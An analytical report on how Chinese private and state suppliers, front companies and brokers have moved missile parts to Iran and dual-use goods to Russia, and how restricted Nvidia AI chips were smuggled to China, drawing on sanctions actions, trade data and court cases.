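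By 2014 Li seemed to be making goods as well as trading them. King's College London linked him to a large graphite factory and suggested that he might be moving into fibre-optic gyroscopes. In *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, Liu (2018) used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to argue that Li was still active, with help from family and associates.

China may have jailed Li in 2019. Krzyzaniak cites evidence from a German documentary: Li's older brother could not reach him, a neighbour said he was in jail, and US officials who had often spoken about him went quiet. The Lawfare article mentions a possible secret deal between the two governments. All of this is circumstantial. If China did jail him, it did so without taking public credit, which would suggest that it tolerates private sellers less than its public statements imply.

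Li's business seems to have outlasted him. In May 2023 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an alleged employee of Li's graphite company, Sinotech Dalian. They accused him of a scheme to supply Iran with high-grade graphite between 2019 and 2022. Documentary-makers who entered the factory in August 2021 found rusted machinery and nobody there. Krzyzaniak still concludes that it was operating, because the company was legally active, a satellite image from October 2021 showed a truck at the warehouse, and Li's younger brother, the majority owner, allegedly said so. The evidence that the company survived is reasonable, but there is little to show how much it sold. The indictment describes two payments of several thousand dollars each.

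The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, considers China complicit in Iran's procurement because China has been slow to prosecute or extradite Li and his associates. That record supports the claim that China tolerated the procurement, but not that it directed it.

### State companies that kept selling

Private traders never entirely replaced state companies. In 2011 Wuhan Sanjiang Import and Export exported six eight-axle off-road vehicles to North Korea as lumber transporters. UN and US investigators later found that North Korea had turned them into mobile launchers for ballistic missiles. Both the exporter and the manufacturer belonged to a group overseen by the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), China's largest missile producer.

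The timber story gave the company a possible defence, as the lamp-post story had for H+H Metalform in Germany. But the company belonged to a group that made missiles, so it was better placed than most to see that an eight-axle off-road carrier could also carry them. Lincy notes that China later exported three-axle trucks that North Korea converted for guided rockets, even though the UN investigators had recommended against such sales.

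Wuhan Sanjiang went on selling elsewhere. In 2014 it shipped defence-related items to the Pakistani organisation that develops the Shaheen ballistic missiles, and in 2017 it sent parts usable in missile transporters and launchers to another Pakistani entity. The US Treasury sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang in 2017 for selling more than $1 million worth of navigation instruments and sensors to an Iranian military electronics company. The State Department sanctioned it again in 2020.

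These sales suggest two changes that only partly overlap. The goods changed from complete weapons to parts with civilian uses, and the typical seller changed from a state company to a private one. Wuhan Sanjiang changed what it sold but remained a state company. In the paperwork, its sale of navigation instruments might have looked much like one of Li's sales.

Some large state transfers also appear to have continued. Saudi Arabia reportedly received a newer Chinese missile, the DF-21, in 2007, and private analysts think China may have helped it build a missile-engine plant that they identified in 2019. China has not confirmed the missile sale. Chinese state companies also openly export armed drones, including models at or near the missile regime's strictest category.

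State companies also remain important as buyers. The Wisconsin Project's *Proliferation to and from China Over Four Decades* describes them as the main beneficiaries of dual-use technology illegally exported from the United States. They often use private brokers to get it. Hong Wei Xian, who was arrested in 2010, had used his own small company to try to buy more than 1,000 radiation-resistant memory chips for a state aerospace group. He asked the American supplier to split the order and ship it through several countries.

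### Why the sellers changed

Scholars had begun to write about the change in sellers by the 2010s. Bowen, Stewart and Salisbury (2013) wrote that the type of Chinese entity involved and the level of government complicity had changed significantly. *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (2016), published in the *China Quarterly*, noted that few scholars had systematically studied which kinds of company took part and how their behaviour had changed.

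China's non-proliferation commitments are a good explanation for the state companies' retreat, but they cannot explain why private sales grew. The timing of the retreat fits, and the transfers that declined most were the ones the commitments covered most clearly. The Chinese government can also enforce a promise about whole missiles fairly easily, because it owns the few companies that make them.

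New export laws probably also restrained state companies more than private ones. A licensing office can keep track of a few large exporters, but thousands of small traders may never apply for a licence. The Washington Times (2011) reported on a leaked US assessment that said Chinese authorities were failing to examine missile-related sales properly. Some firms changed their names and falsified shipping documents, and some may have used government connections to get round the rules. Bowen and colleagues urged China to put more resources into the agencies responsible and into outreach to industry.

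Commercial reform explains the growth of private suppliers. Lincy points out that private enterprise was expanding in China just as the government began to tighten its rules. Firms that could make or buy precision instruments for civilian customers could also sell them to Iran. Shanghai Zhen Tai, for example, had both a state nuclear company and a North Korean agent as customers. On this view, much of the shift would have happened even if Beijing had never signed any agreements, because private companies were taking over more of Chinese trade.

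US sanctions gave state companies a further reason to be careful. Large ones have much to lose because they want foreign partners, technology and bank services. Lincy notes that many of the private suppliers do no business in the United States and may suffer little from sanctions. This difference could push the trade towards small firms even if nobody planned it. But sanctions do not always deter state companies. The State Department had to sanction Wuhan Sanjiang, a state company, less than three years after the Treasury did.

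It is hard to tell whether Beijing deliberately moved the trade to sellers it could disown or simply gave enforcement a low priority. The evidence would look much the same either way, with traders staying in business and diplomats objecting to sanctions. Beijing did have motives to let some of the trade continue. Wu, a specialist in international relations, attributes China's mixed compliance partly to its interests in South Asia and its need for oil.

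Two points count against a deliberate plan. China could not easily deny Wuhan Sanjiang's sales, because anyone could trace the company to a state missile group. And if China did jail Li, he is less likely to have been a protected agent. Neither point rules out deniable sales in particular cases. On the available evidence, China's commitments and laws explain most of the state companies' retreat, and the growth of private business explains why private sellers replaced them. Weak enforcement then let the new sellers stay in business. At least some of that weakness looks like a choice, because the United States had repeatedly told Beijing about Li.

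### Suppliers to Iran in 2025 and 2026

Recent US sanctions have mostly targeted small companies that replace one another. In February 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a group of Hong Kong companies that bought Western technology for PKGB, an Iranian company that supplies the country's drone and missile programmes. A year later it sanctioned new front companies that it said PKGB was using to rebuild the network.

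U.S. sanctions came faster after UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September 2025. On 1 October the U.S. Treasury sanctioned 38 people and companies from Iran and China over goods that included surface-to-air missiles and American-made helicopter parts, according to Iran International. More rounds followed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In May the Treasury named Hitex Insulation Ningbo, a Chinese company that it said had supplied or tried to supply millions of dollars' worth of carbon fibre and other aerospace materials for a Revolutionary Guards body that researches and tests ballistic missiles. In June it sanctioned nine more targets, including people and companies in China and Hong Kong.

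The latest of these sanctions rounds against weapons procurement, on 29 September 2026, covered 13 people and entities (Shalal, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*, 2026). One was Seyyed Asghar Alizadeh Tabatabai, who the Treasury said represented Iran's defence ministry in Beijing and coordinated purchases of finished weapons and dual-use parts. *OFAC Expands Operation Economic Outcast With Actions Targeting Iranian Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also lists a Hong Kong company, EC Mojo Technology, in connection with electronics for Iranian drones and missiles.

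Sanctions of this kind are administrative decisions that the government can make without first proving its case in court. The ten Treasury targets in the law firm's summary include an Iranian official but no Chinese state company. So the buying side of this network was state-linked, while its known Chinese suppliers were private. Private trade explains the supply of finished weapons less well, because somebody in China has to make them. Rajagopalan's *Helping Iran, China is a Party in the War* cites an April 2026 CNN report that China was preparing to send Iran shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles through third countries. China denied the report. If it was right, direct state supply was resuming alongside the private trade.

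The trade in parts appears to be large. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of Iranian customs data that found about 1,300 air shipments from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026. The shipments contained dual-use goods such as motors and satellite-navigation devices. It is hard to tell from the count who owned the companies that sent them.

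Some sellers hardly hide their trade. On 5 March 2026, during the war, Xiamen Victory Technology sent out an email expressing sympathy with Iran and offering engines of the type used in Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. One copy reached the Wisconsin Project, apparently by accident. The sender later said that the company had not exported any engines to Iran or Russia. Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions* reports that Chinese exporters used to mislabel some shipments to get round Western sanctions. Former Treasury officials and weapons analysts said that in many cases the exporters no longer do this.

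## How a private supply chain works

Xiamen Victory offered drone engines to strangers by email, but most private transfers pass through several firms, each with a narrow job. Iran Watch's *The Convergence and Evolution of Two Networks Supplying Iran's UAV Program* describes one such chain, based partly on US Treasury allegations. The customer, an arm of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, seems to have ordered through a front company, Saman Industrial Group, to avoid dealing directly with an Iranian middleman named Ardakani. Ardakani used trading firms in Hong Kong, brokers in Malaysia and shippers in the United Arab Emirates, and arranged purchases totaling hundreds of thousands of dollars. The firms abroad did not need to know about one another or the aerospace force.

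### From the order to the payment

The customer knows what the part is for and how precise it has to be. It makes no profit on the goods, though its buying agents sometimes do. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *GRU involvement in importing dual-use goods* describes roughly a hundred officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who spend their working days on product codes, price quotes and logistics. These officers identify what Russian arms makers need and also find the suppliers, so they can inflate prices for personal gain, for example to pay for a comfortable stay in Hong Kong. Customers leave evidence in their order lists and, eventually, in the markings on parts that investigators find in the wreckage of their weapons.

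A broker takes a part number and finds a seller willing to quote a price. He needs the specification and usually learns the destination, since it affects the price, but he doesn't need to know which weapon the part will go into. He earns the difference between what he pays and what he charges, and he leaves behind emails and quotations. A sale may involve several brokers in succession. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* points out that microchips are small and therefore cheap to resell, so they often pass through several distributors before anyone exports them to Russia. A distributor near the start of the chain may honestly believe it is selling to another distributor.

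The front company gives the manufacturer a believable customer. Its operator knows that the real buyer is someone else, but the manufacturer sees only a website and a registration certificate. The front company earns a margin on the resale, or its owner takes a fee for the use of its name. Its incorporation papers, annual returns, address and email account stay on record after it closes, and investigators use them to connect it with its successor.

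A freight forwarder books the transport and fills in the forms. It knows the weight, the declared contents and the next address, but has little commercial reason to ask more because it earns the same fee whatever is in the box. Its waybills and customs declarations are often the best record of where the goods went. Some shippers know much more. In 2024, a vessel owned by Unico Shipping, a Hong Kong company, carried sensitive machinery bound for Iran's defence industry. When inspectors took an interest, the company was prepared to falsify the papers to hide the Iranian end user, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*.

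The consignee in a third country receives the goods and sends them on, usually for a handling margin. It may not know the end user, but it must know that the goods are not staying in the country. The timing of shipments can reveal its role. The Greek Courier (2026) reported on German investigators' files about a network that routed goods to Russia, often through Turkey. Goods often entered Russia five to ten days after leaving the EU, which leaves little time for a genuine local sale. The investigators suspect that a Turkish company, MR Global, was a nominal buyer that served as a transit point.

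Banks can see who is paying whom and how much, but not what is being shipped. A sanctions penalty would cost them far more than they earn in fees, and their records last for years. Dollar payments are the most exposed because they generally clear through American banks, which is how US authorities built their case against Li Fangwei. Russian buyers can now use stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) instead. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* calls stablecoins and the brokers who exchange them indispensable for cross-border settlement. Stablecoin payments bypass banks but still leave a trail, because most are recorded on ledgers that anyone can read, although the ledgers don't name the owners.

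### Why the goods go through third countries

The simplest reason to use a third country is that the sale may be legal there. Neither Turkey nor Hong Kong has joined the Western controls on Russia, so a trader in either place can often resell a chip without breaking local law. Legitimate trade also provides cover. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a series from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), found that Western countries send so many of the relevant goods to Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey that nobody can realistically separate legitimate exports from re-exports to Russia.

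StateWatch's *Hong Kong Express for Russian Weapons* lists Hong Kong's other attractions: quick registration and liquidation of companies, rules that let owners hide their identities, low taxes, and a reputation as a financial centre that keeps Western producers from asking questions. Visitors to a company's address often find little there. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production via shell cos* (2024) cites an investigation that traced at least four companies in this trade to one seventh-floor office. The office seemed unoccupied, and nobody answered the door.

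Malaysia, which Salisbury has used as a case study of third countries in proliferation networks, has played several roles. Workers there made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, and two of Ardakani's brokers were Malaysian companies. More recently, Malaysia began supplying Russia with bearings, optical components and similar goods. Russia's imports of these goods from Malaysia peaked at $20 million a month in August 2024 and fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Malaysia has skilled machinists, busy ports and a large electronics industry, which would also attract legitimate buyers. It passed a law on strategic exports in 2010, so the lack of such a law cannot explain the later cases.

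The evidence is also spread across countries. The manufacturer's records are in one country, the consignee's in another and the customer's in a third, so an investigator in the first has to ask the other two for help. If the customer's country regards the sale as legal, it has little reason to cooperate.

### Emily Liu and Room 1605

A front company needs an address, and in Hong Kong it can get one from a company secretary, a firm that registers companies, files their annual returns and often lets them use its office address. Honest businesses use these firms too. The procurement network of Emily Liu, a Chinese national also known as Baoxia Liu, has relied heavily on them.

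US prosecutors have charged Liu and three associates with smuggling American electronic components through China and Hong Kong to Iranian military bodies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran* (2024). The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) dates the alleged scheme from May 2007 to at least July 2020. The group allegedly used several front companies interchangeably, including one that advertised itself as a professional supplier of electronic components and another that advertised itself as a global technology company. These are charges, not convictions. Pishtaz (2025) reported that the US State Department was offering up to $15 million for information about the four.

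The Wisconsin Project traced the network through Hong Kong company records. In 2014 Liu's sister hired Vfon, a firm in Room 1605A of the Ho King Commercial Center, as secretary for one company. She registered another company there a year later. The US Treasury sanctioned both companies and Liu in 2017, and the companies dissolved. Vfon kept operating until it went dormant in 2023, when its owner moved another of his firms, Jinzhong, into Room 1605. Jinzhong took over Vfon's email address. In 2024 Liu's brother-in-law used Jinzhong to set up Micro Device, a new company that supplied the same Iranian maker of radars and missile guidance. The Treasury sanctioned Micro Device in October 2025.

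Another company secretary, Tenyan, operated down the corridor in Office 4. Its clients included a different company belonging to Liu's brother-in-law, a front for the Iranian drone supplier PKGB, and companies that diverted goods to Russia. These clients may not have known one another, but they all relied on the same small office.

Since 2024 BIS has put such addresses on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send any item BIS controls to any company there. It has listed 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. The research firm Kharon counted more than 1,400 entities at the 16 addresses listed in 2024, or nearly 90 per address, so each listing covers far more companies than a sanction on a single shell. But company secretaries can move. Tenyan left Office 4 within about a month of BIS listing the office, and Jinzhong left Room 1605 in January 2025, nine months before BIS listed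 the room. Jinzhong also resigned as secretary of Micro Device and Unico Shipping, in each case about a month after the Treasury sanctioned the company. Company secretaries seem to respond to pressure, though they may find it easier to change offices than to vet their clients.

### Russia's imports since 2022

The best data on private supply come from Russia's purchases since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western governments have agreed a list of the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons, from integrated circuits to computer-controlled machine tools. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) tracks Russia's imports of these goods. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so KSE adds up what other countries report exporting to Russia, using UN trade statistics and Chinese and Taiwanese customs figures.

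The July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that direct exports to Russia from the countries applying the controls have practically disappeared. China's share of the reported trade rose from 25–30% before the war to at least 75%. The total value of imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though Russia's arms industry was expanding. Imports rose only for machine tools and their components. Russia found integrated circuits the hardest to replace. In 2021 it bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands, and Hong Kong, now the largest source, has not replaced even that amount.

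An earlier set of figures, which Aris reported, shows how the routes for this technology changed.

| Goods sent to Russia from | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries, directly | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |

How far total imports fell is much less certain. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) put imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half. Part of the difference may come from the periods compared, but Risinger and colleagues also found that exporting countries, especially China and Hong Kong, report much less than Russian transaction records show. The UAE reports no product-level data, and Corisk and SITE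 (2026) found very large growth in its imports from the United States, Japan and France in late 2025. KSE Institute titled its tracker for the third quarter of 2026 *Official Trade Data May Understate Russia's Imports of War-Critical Goods*.

The tracker also gives an idea of what firms in the middle of the chain earn. For each type of goods and each month, Risinger and Hilgenstock compared the price per item that Russia paid with the price that other buyers paid, after capping extreme values. By 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300%, or four times what China's other customers paid. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined. A Bank of Finland study measured price changes instead. It found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9%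 for others, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports, from the same study, that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in value while their volume fell by 13%.

The estimated mark-up depends heavily on the method used, and some of it may reflect Russia buying more expensive models. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. But both studies found that sellers charged Russia more as it came to depend on them. The figures do not show how the manufacturers, brokers and payment agents divide the extra money.

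They also do not show who the Russian buyers were, so they cannot be used to separate intelligence fronts from ordinary trading firms. Individual cases allow a rough comparison. The Estonian service identified at least ten GRU officers among current and former senior staff at Neptun Ko, a Moscow trading company. In the first year of the full-scale war, its director obtained more than €500,000 worth of semiconductors and other components through one Chinese supplier. Another buyer, Treydtuls, acquired 22 tons of equipment from Germany for $554,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia-registered firm smuggles sensitive technology from EU into country*. Its reported owner also controls part of a network that the United States accuses of working for Russian intelligence. Obshchaya Gazeta's *Russian spy network smuggles sensitive EU tech despite sanctions* reports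 that, according to emails in a US indictment, Russia's security service, the FSB, had licensed one company in that network to handle state secrets.

The ordinary distributors were far bigger. Compel, a microelectronics company founded in 1993, seems to have kept moving tens of millions of dollars' worth of components through Europe and Hong Kong after the invasion, according to The Republic of Agora (2023). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* found that six importers had bought more than $65 million worth of the most sensitive goods by the end of 2023, an average of about $11 million each. The United States did not sanction these importers until 2024.

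This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because intelligence services hide their purchases better and the known sums come from a few invoices and customs records. The two kinds of buyer may also want different things. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* describes a Cypriot company that dealt with more than 50 suppliers, mostly European, as part of a scheme to equip an underwater surveillance system. German investigators concluded that the Russian companies involved worked closely with intelligence agencies. A German court convicted one trader, who appealed. Intelligence officers may find it worthwhile to procure specialised equipment like this themselves, but a country at war needs ordinary distributors to get chips by the million, as Risinger and colleagues also argue.

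### Which links are worth removing

In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argued that governments should target the hubs of proliferation networks. This works best against a star-shaped network, in which suppliers and customers all deal through one centre. Khan's network was close to a star in how it supplied designs, so without him the other members had little to sell except parts.

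The best target differs in other structures. In a simple chain, where each firm knows only its neighbours, removing any link stops the goods. The best target is therefore the link that takes longest to replace, which is more likely to be a specialised manufacturer than a shell company. In a dense web, where many brokers know many suppliers, removing one member has little effect, so a government has to act on something the members share. Liu's network had features of both a star and a web. Its front companies were disposable, but the same family kept setting them up and returning to the same few offices.

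Service providers may be the scarcest part of such a network. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), a study of offshore finance, found that wealth managers connected sanctioned Russian oligarchs both to their many companies and to one another. Managing oligarchs' money differs from procuring missile parts, but both require people who know how to set up companies and keep them running. The Estonian service similarly argues that the individual links in a procurement network are easy to replace but the experts who organise them are few, and it recommends exposing the professionals who create shell companies.

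Removing links one at a time achieves little when a buyer has many routes. Suppose a buyer has *n* routes that fail independently, and each works with probability *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.3, one route gives the buyer a 30% chance of success, five give 83% and ten give 97%. If enforcement halves *p* to 0.15, ten routes still give 80%, and if the buyer responds by opening ten more, the chance rises to 96%.

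Real routes are not independent. Suppose instead that all ten routes use the same bank, that the bank has a 50% chance of refusing the business, and that each route works 60% of the time if the bank cooperates. Each route still has a 30% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 97% to just under 50%. Adding more routes barely helps, because they all fail if the bank refuses.

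India's exports to Russia show how this can happen. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of a group of goods that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September. In July a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association to warn banks about such payments. A US order of December 2023 made the threat credible by allowing sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. A single warning to the banks could affect every exporter at once. The Insider describes Chinese and Turkish banks as the only participants really able to stop such transactions.

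Sanctions on individual buyers look much weaker. The Institute for Science and International Security found that only two Russian importers stopped buying restricted goods after the United States sanctioned them, though its data end in 2023, too early to measure the effect of the threat to banks. Pressure on banks also has limits. If payment had suddenly become harder after the December order, the premium that Russia paid China might have risen, but Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate increase.

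The formula also measures the chance of at least one success, which is the right measure for a blueprint or a sample centrifuge because a buyer needs to get it only once. A missile factory needs a steady supply, and the number of shipments it can expect is *n* × *p*, which halves when *p* halves. Enforcement that does little to stop the transfer of a design can therefore still cut a factory's output.

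### What looser chains lose

A buyer who relies on strangers has to trust them without being able to sue them. Libya, for example, paid for pipes from South Africa that never arrived. Even the GRU's companies have this problem, because they still depend on outside suppliers. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that the companies' customers complain of delays and poor-quality goods. It adds that GRU buyers can call on intelligence officers at Russian embassies when they meet partners abroad. Those officers may help them check a supplier, but the buyers still don't control the factory.

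Quality also suffers when the right part is too hard to get. Military-grade chips tolerate high temperatures, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes Russia using ordinary chips instead, with heat sinks and thick insulation to keep them cool. These substitutes work to some extent, so a control can deny Russia a part and still leave it with a usable weapon.

Technical knowledge is harder to buy from a trader than equipment is. China sent personnel to maintain Saudi Arabia's missiles, and Khan supplied manufacturing manuals along with his centrifuges. A Hong Kong shell company can deliver a gyroscope but usually cannot help an engineer who can't get it to work. This lack of support matters less for Russia, which has a large arms industry, than it did for Libya.

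Private sellers also have to find customers, which makes secrecy difficult. *The West Builds the Chips, China Supplies Them, Russia Fires the Missiles*, by Moiseienko, cites leaked documents that describe Chinese distributors and Russian intermediaries using trade shows and direct commercial offers to reach Russian arms companies. Each extra firm also keeps invoices and emails that may leak. But dividing the work among more firms leaves each with less to reveal. Tahir could tell the Malaysian police about the money, the factory and the ships because he had handled all three, whereas a freight agent who has only forwarded boxes can tell investigators little more than where the boxes went next.

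## How AI chips are smuggled

Court cases show most clearly how restricted AI chips get into China, and they describe the same kinds of front companies, brokers and freight forwarders as the trade in missile parts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five US prosecutions by December 2026, although the number depends on whether one treats Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-based investigation, as one case or several. Taiwanese prosecutors have brought another case. News reports give different sums for the same case because some count everything a company ordered and others count only what reached China.

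Each scheme needed a nominal customer to whom the supplier could lawfully sell. In the Florida and Texas cases, the customer was usually an American company, which made the sale look domestic. In the others, the paperwork listed a user in Asia outside China.

### American companies as buyers

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, which never handled a property deal, as a front to buy Nvidia chips, and Brian Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. A sale between two American companies needs no export licence, so no licensing officer would have seen it. The group then allegedly sent the chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using false paperwork and fake contracts to hide their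 destination.

The indictment alleges that the group tried to export chips four times. Two shipments took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s, both newer and more powerful chips. The Justice Department did not explain how investigators found the group. Investigators arrested Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, on 19 November 2025. The indictment accuses all four of conspiring to break export controls and launder money.

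Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Hao Global was the buyer on paper and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News. The Wire China used court documents to reconstruct the company's largest known order. In January 2025, Hsu agreed to pay the computer maker Lenovo $55.6 million for 300 Nvidia baseboards, circuit boards that each carried eight chips, for a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

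Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three parts, starting with 32 baseboards. The next month, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta stopped what was reported as 32 chips. If these were the 32 baseboards, which hold eight chips each, the agents stopped 256 chips.

Hsu and others exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips, but prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

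After buying chips through an American front company, smugglers still have to get them out of the country. Gatekeeper investigators also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels in US warehouses with ones naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the alleged conspiracy from November 2023, so the scheme may have run for 18 months before the seizure.

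The US Department of Justice alleges that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, helped to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed that they should be told not to mention China. After US agents detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The Wire China reported that Gong and Yuan have both pleaded not guilty.

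A dispute over White House records complicated a chip-smuggling case in Houston before trial. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce private White House communications about China policy, including material on President Trump's deals to let vetted Chinese customers have advanced Nvidia chips. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the order in effect made the president part of the prosecution team. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time.

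Hoyt reversed himself on 15 June 2026, in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The reversal narrowed what prosecutors had to hand over but did not exclude any evidence from the trial.

Another US case involves text messages about a cover story. According to court records reported by Fortune (2026), Zheng, one of three alleged conspirators, told another, Kelly, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly replied that they had already told other people, Zheng allegedly wrote that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. As of mid-May 2026, the government had until June to decide whether to bring formal charges.

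### Customers elsewhere in Asia

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, allegedly told suppliers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department did not require a licence to send the hardware to either country. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, freight companies then took the servers on to China. In one order, Earthmade bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

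The Tom's Hardware article *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged smuggling to 2023 and 2024. Agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. He has not been convicted. The indictment draws on bank records and emails, which can support a prosecution years after the servers were shipped.

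The largest case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In the transducer case, the manufacturer's own sales staff in Shanghai supplied the false customer names. US prosecutors allege similar insider involvement at Super Micro, but at a much higher level. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

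The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1 and Tom's Hardware places in Thailand. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Super Micro.

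Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted to China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Some news reports give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors have not said how much of the rest went to China.

The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. Super Micro's compliance staff audited a warehouse in August 2025. Surveillance cameras later recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to prepare some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The video is unusually direct evidence of concealment. The Justice Department did not say what first made investigators suspicious. A replica with the right label can pass an inspection if nobody switches it on. Proposals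 for chips that can report their own location are meant to address this weakness.

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracies in the March indictment and to a fourth, to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did, because Sun's plea establishes only Sun's own guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was free on a $5 million bond, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026. In late November, Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* described the charges against Liaw as allegations and did not mention a verdict. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty.

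Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which calls itself a victim of the scheme. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. On 13 November its home affairs ministry complained that Super Micro's cooperation had been limited, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged a group that included one Nvidia employee and two employees of Super Micro's Taiwan branch. The case involves 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, which is newer than the chips in the Tampa and Houston cases. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the checks on such an order. The buyer must be on an Nvidia whitelist, must document who will use the servers and for what, and may not resell them.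 If the order is for more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro must also visit the site.

Flying Tiger Technology, a company that sells servers, was the buyer on paper. It had got onto the whitelist by means that prosecutors did not disclose. The servers were supposedly going into a Chief Telecom data centre that lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 of them. Prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager named Chang and one of the Super Micro employees took unsuspecting colleagues to see the data centre, and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there (TNW, 2026). Chang then reported that the inspection was complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

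The alleged plan was simpler than staging dummy servers. The inspectors saw a real data centre before the sale, and the people who could have told them it was too small were part of the scheme.

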